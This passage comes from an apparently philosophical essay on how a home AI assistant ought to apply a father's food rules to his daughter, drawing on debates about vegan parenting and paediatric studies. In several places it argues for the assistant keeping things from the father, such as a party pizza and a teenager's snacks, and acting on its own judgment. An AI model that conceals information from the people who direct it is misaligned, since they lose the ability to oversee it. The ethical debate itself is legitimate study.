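Suppose the father decides that his daughter should lose weight, although her weight is healthy, and tells the assistant to refuse all snacks and second helpings. Like the old rule, this one denies her the biscuits at five o'clock, but it also denies her bread when she says she is hungry and asks for it.

A growing child needs enough to eat, and losing weight has no health benefit for a child who isn't overweight. Research on teenagers has repeatedly linked dieting with later eating disorders. It doesn't show what a father's rule would do to a nine-year-old, because much of it concerns girls who chose to diet, and worry about weight may lead to both the dieting and the disorder. But even a modest risk is too much when the diet wouldn't benefit her.

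The theories differ on when to act. The father may mean well, but his paternalism isn't justified because it doesn't benefit his daughter. On the usual account of parental authority, the state should still leave him alone until serious harm is likely, and a few weeks of small portions may not make it likely. A care ethicist would want someone to respond the first time she says she is hungry.

An assistant needs much less justification to refuse to enforce the diet than anyone would need to take the decision away from the girl's father, because it only withholds its own help and he can still refuse her the bread himself. A sensible policy would be to apply his limits on sweets but never to refuse plain food to a child who says she is hungry, unless a doctor has prescribed the restriction. The assistant should tell him this when he sets the rule, so that it isn't secretly disobeying him.

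The exception for doctors matters for children with Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that can make them feel hungry almost constantly. Their hunger is not good evidence that they need more food, and their families often lock the kitchen on medical advice. The assistant's maker could reasonably ask for a clinician's confirmation before the assistant enforces a rule like this.

If the girl mentions once that she was still hungry after dinner, the assistant can offer her something to eat and tell her father. If she says that she often goes to bed hungry, or that she is afraid of him, it should instead help her contact a children's helpline or another adult she trusts, such as her other parent or a teacher. If she is in immediate danger, it should call the emergency services.

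It is harder to decide whether the assistant should report less urgent suspicions to the authorities by itself. Suppose that one household in a thousand underfeeds a child, and that the assistant flags 90% of those households and 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 households, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and 999 other families, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. These numbers are invented, but serious neglect is rare enough that even an accurate assistant would accuse many innocent parents. Having the company's staff check each alert would reduce the errors, but strangers would be listening to families' conversations at home. Helping the child to reach someone avoids both problems, though it could fail a child who is too young or too frightened to accept the help.

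If the girl asks for a slimming diet herself, the assistant shouldn't write one. It could ask what made her think of it and encourage her to talk to her father or a doctor.

### Religious and vegan households

Some fathers forbid a food for religious or ethical reasons. The biscuits might contain pork gelatine, which a Jewish or Muslim family may avoid, or milk, which vegans don't eat. If a vegan father forbids milk chocolate for the sake of cows, his rule isn't paternalistic, because he isn't interfering for his daughter's good. He therefore needs a different defence, and a critic can't refute the rule just by pointing out that milk would do her no harm.

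Hunt (2019), in *Veganism and Children*, argues that raising a child as a vegan carries some risk to the child's physical health and social life, so parents have a reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh this one. Well-planned vegan diets can be adequate, but he doubts that parents always plan them well. In a British study he cites, 89% of vegan women got too little vitamin B12 from food alone, and only about half took a supplement containing it. As evidence of the social risk, he cites a survey of 233 American vegans in which about a quarter had less contact with a friend after the friend learned of their diet. Hunt admits that all of this evidence is about adults.

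An adult may accept such risks for himself, but Hunt thinks imposing them on someone else is different. You might have a duty to help stop a thief but no right to force a bystander to join you. As a moderate approach, he suggests that vegan parents might serve meat or fish a few times a week and let the child choose what to eat at school and at friends' houses.

Alvaro (2019), in a reply also called *Veganism and Children*, argues that vegan parents have a duty to raise their children as vegans. He says that omnivores can eat badly too, and that many children already avoid some foods because of an allergy or a religion. He compares asking vegans to give up their principles to avoid awkward questions to asking Jain parents in America not to raise their children as Jains because most people there are Christian. This is a good answer to Hunt's social argument, because awkwardness at a birthday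 party is a poor reason to abandon a serious moral belief, especially when parents can bring a vegan cupcake for their child.

Alvaro is much less convincing about health. He claims that no vegan, adult or child, has ever fallen ill because of the diet. In *Vegan diet and nutritional status in infants, children and adolescents* (Verduci, Kӧglmeier and colleagues, 2025), a European committee of children's doctors reviewed ten studies covering about 1,500 vegan children. In one, 6% of the vegan children and none of the omnivores had mild anaemia. A pooled analysis that the committee cites found B12 deficiency in 13% of vegans and 3.2% of omnivores.

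The committee's findings don't support a ban either. Most of the studies found no significant difference in height or in weight relative to height, and vegan children had healthier cholesterol levels. Verduci and colleagues conclude that a nutritionally complete vegan diet may be possible for children, but the available evidence can't confirm it. They recommend B12 supplements and regular check-ups. Newer evidence is slightly less favourable but very limited. *Growth parameters and IGF-1 axis biomarkers differ* (Allner, Kiess and colleagues, 2026) found that vegans aged 10 and over in Leipzig were shorter than vegetarians at the same stage of puberty, but the study included only 12 vegans.

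A vegan father who gives his daughter her supplements is therefore well within his authority, and so is a father who keeps a kosher kitchen. The assistant can decline to order milk chocolate and tell her why the family avoids it. It can remind her father to give her B12 at the dose her doctor recommends. In one Czech study, 28 of 69 vegan children had unusually high B12 levels, probably from taking too much.

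The father's conviction gives him less reason to control what his daughter eats away from home. If she mentions that she ate pepperoni pizza at a party, the assistant shouldn't tell him. Care ethicists would also want the assistant to help her take part in parties, for example by finding a recipe for a vegan cake to share.

Alvaro suggests that a vegan child who is asked about her diet could say she is allergic to meat or dairy. That might make lunch at school easier, but nobody should tell the assistant this. If it recorded a false allergy, it might call an ambulance when she ate cheese, or the family might get used to ignoring its warnings.

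Religious fasts need more care if the child has diabetes. People who fast while taking insulin risk low blood sugar, and BMJ Best Practice's *Primary prevention* advises them to agree beforehand on a treatment plan that is safe and respects the tradition. An assistant that helps a family keep a fast must still let the child have glucose whenever she needs it.

### A child who refuses meat

Suppose the father serves chicken and his daughter won't eat it because she thinks killing animals is wrong. This isn't unusual. Alvaro quotes a parent whose son stopped eating meat at about three, because it was made of animals, and still hadn't eaten any at six. Alvaro concludes that children naturally understand that animals aren't food, but he took the story from an online forum, where parents whose children kept eating chicken had no reason to post.

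The girl's refusal deserves more respect than her request for biscuits. She can give a moral reason for refusing, and she is asking only not to be made to eat something. Making her eat it would be a greater intrusion than denying her a biscuit, and experiments on pressure suggest that it might not work. Her father still decides what to buy and cook, so he doesn't owe her a separate dinner every night.

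A father may reasonably worry about his daughter's health when she becomes a vegetarian, but a diet with eggs and milk is easier to get right than a vegan one. In Allner's study, vegetarian children were about as tall as omnivores. The assistant can suggest a lentil dish the whole family might like and tell her father which nutrients to watch. If he orders the assistant to coax her back to chicken or hide it in her soup, the assistant should decline, because she would eat the chicken only because she was deceived.

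The assistant's choice is harder if a child who has given up meat also drops eggs, then bread, then lunch. A young person can use a diet adopted for moral reasons to hide that she is eating less and less. An adult should ask her about this, and the assistant should encourage the adult to do so, without assuming that every child who gives up meat is ill.

### The same request at four and at fifteen

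A four-year-old who asks for the biscuits can't judge much about nutrition and will struggle to wait for Saturday. The assistant should follow her father's rule and call him if she gets upset. It probably shouldn't give her any food unless an adult is nearby, since small children can choke. It can still let her choose between two snacks her father has approved.

The fifteen-year-old can buy biscuits on the way home, so locking the cupboard would achieve little and would insult her. Franklin-Hall defends restrictions on teenagers but requires a likely benefit, and refusing her one biscuit would do her hardly any good. The assistant can mention that her father is saving the packet for guests, since that concerns who owns the biscuits. Otherwise it should let her decide and keep her snacks private.

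At this age, a parent's authority and a child's autonomy conflict most over diets based on conviction. Hunt thinks it is plausibly not up to a parent whether a fifteen-year-old eats meat. He draws on the philosopher Tom Regan, who held that animals have rights but that young children, like cats, can't violate those rights because they can't act on moral principles. On Hunt's reading, parents needn't forbid meat to a child too young to do wrong, and have no authority to forbid it once she is old enough to be morally responsible.

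The argument is too simple. A nine-year-old is partly responsible for what she does, and parents forbid fifteen-year-olds to steal because they are old enough to know better. If eating meat violates an animal's rights, a vegan father could forbid his daughter to eat it for the same reason. But she may sincerely disagree with him about animals, as many adults do, and by fifteen she has a strong claim to decide that question for herself.

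Suppose the daughter wants the assistant to order a pepperoni pizza with her own money. She should decide what she eats, but her father has some say over what comes into his kitchen. The assistant could decline to have the pizza delivered to the house, but leave her free to meet her friends at the pizzeria.

Eating disorders often begin in adolescence, so repeatedly skipping meals may be more worrying at fifteen than at four. But a fifteen-year-old is also entitled to more privacy, so the assistant has less right to report skipped meals. It should raise the matter with her first, and tell an adult if her health seems to be in danger.

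### Two parents with different rules

The girl's father allows one sweet a day and her mother allows two. Philosophers have debated a harder version, in which one parent wants to raise the child vegan and the other doesn't. Hunt proposed that each parent should compromise, as a gift that respects the other's authority. Milburn (2022), in *Should vegans compromise?*, objects that respecting animals' rights is a duty of justice, which people shouldn't compromise on lightly. Alvaro (2020), in *Vegan parents and children*, rejects any compromise. Hunt (2021), in *A defence of parental compromise concerning veganism*, replies that compromising over justice is often permissible, and that justice itself may sometimes require it.

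Hunt has a point, because both parents have authority over the child and neither parent's certainty proves the other wrong. Still, no parent should have to compromise over a nut allergy. A second sweet raises no question of justice or safety, so even Milburn's objection gives these parents no reason to refuse a compromise. They might agree on one sweet on weekdays and two at weekends.

The assistant still needs a rule to follow until the parents agree. It would be better to follow whichever parent is looking after the child at the time, and tell both parents that their rules differ, than to always apply the stricter limit, which would let either parent veto any food. This gives more influence to the parent who feeds the child more often, which a care ethicist would probably welcome. For allergies and other medical risks, the assistant should apply the stricter rule until the parents have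 checked with a doctor.

If the parents live apart, each should normally decide about sweets in their own home. The mother's assistant shouldn't enforce the father's limit or tell him what their daughter ate at the weekend, even if both devices come from the same company. Parents in a custody dispute might use that information against each other. Information about her allergy or her insulin should be available in both homes, because her medical needs are the same in each.

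### A question about one biscuit

Sometimes the girl asks only whether a biscuit is really bad for her. For a healthy child the honest answer is no, although having sugar often can damage her teeth. The assistant can add that her father wants her to be hungry for dinner.

The father may complain that the assistant undermines him by telling his daughter the truth, since she will now tell him that even the speaker says biscuits are fine. But one biscuit can be harmless and still be against the rule, and his reason about dinner still holds. If the rule works only while she believes something false, he needs a better reason for it. He can ask the assistant to send some questions to him, but he doesn't have the authority to make it frighten her with false claims.

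The assistant needs the child's medical history even to answer a question. "One biscuit won't hurt you" is wrong for a child with a nut allergy, and for a child with coeliac disease if the biscuit contains gluten. Questions of belief need similar care. If the child asks whether it is wrong to eat pork, the assistant can explain what her family believes and why, and say that other people disagree.

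If the girl asks whether a biscuit will make her fat, the assistant can tell her that one won't, and ask whether somebody has said something about her weight. A child who asks this after every snack may be anxious about her body, and she needs to talk to an adult more than she needs more information about sugar.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the assistant should do | What remains in doubt |
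|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy | Refuse the biscuits, offer a safe snack and alert an adult if she has eaten one | Whether it really knows what is in the tin |
| Low blood sugar | Direct her to juice or glucose despite the ban, and fetch an adult | Whether she is low, if she can't test |
| Slimming diet at a healthy weight | Decline to refuse plain food when she is hungry, and tell her father so | When to involve someone outside the family |
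| Religious or vegan home | Follow the rule at home and leave her free elsewhere | How well a vegan diet supports growth |
| Child who refuses meat | Respect the refusal and suggest other meals | Whether the refusal hides an eating disorder |
| Four-year-old | Follow the rule and call a parent | How much choice to offer her |
| Fifteen-year-old | Let her decide and keep her snacks private | When a risk to her health outweighs her privacy |
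| Parents who disagree | Follow the parent in charge, tell both, and be strict about medical risks | Whether this gives one parent too much influence |
| Question about one biscuit | Answer truthfully and give her father's reason | Whether she is really asking about her weight |
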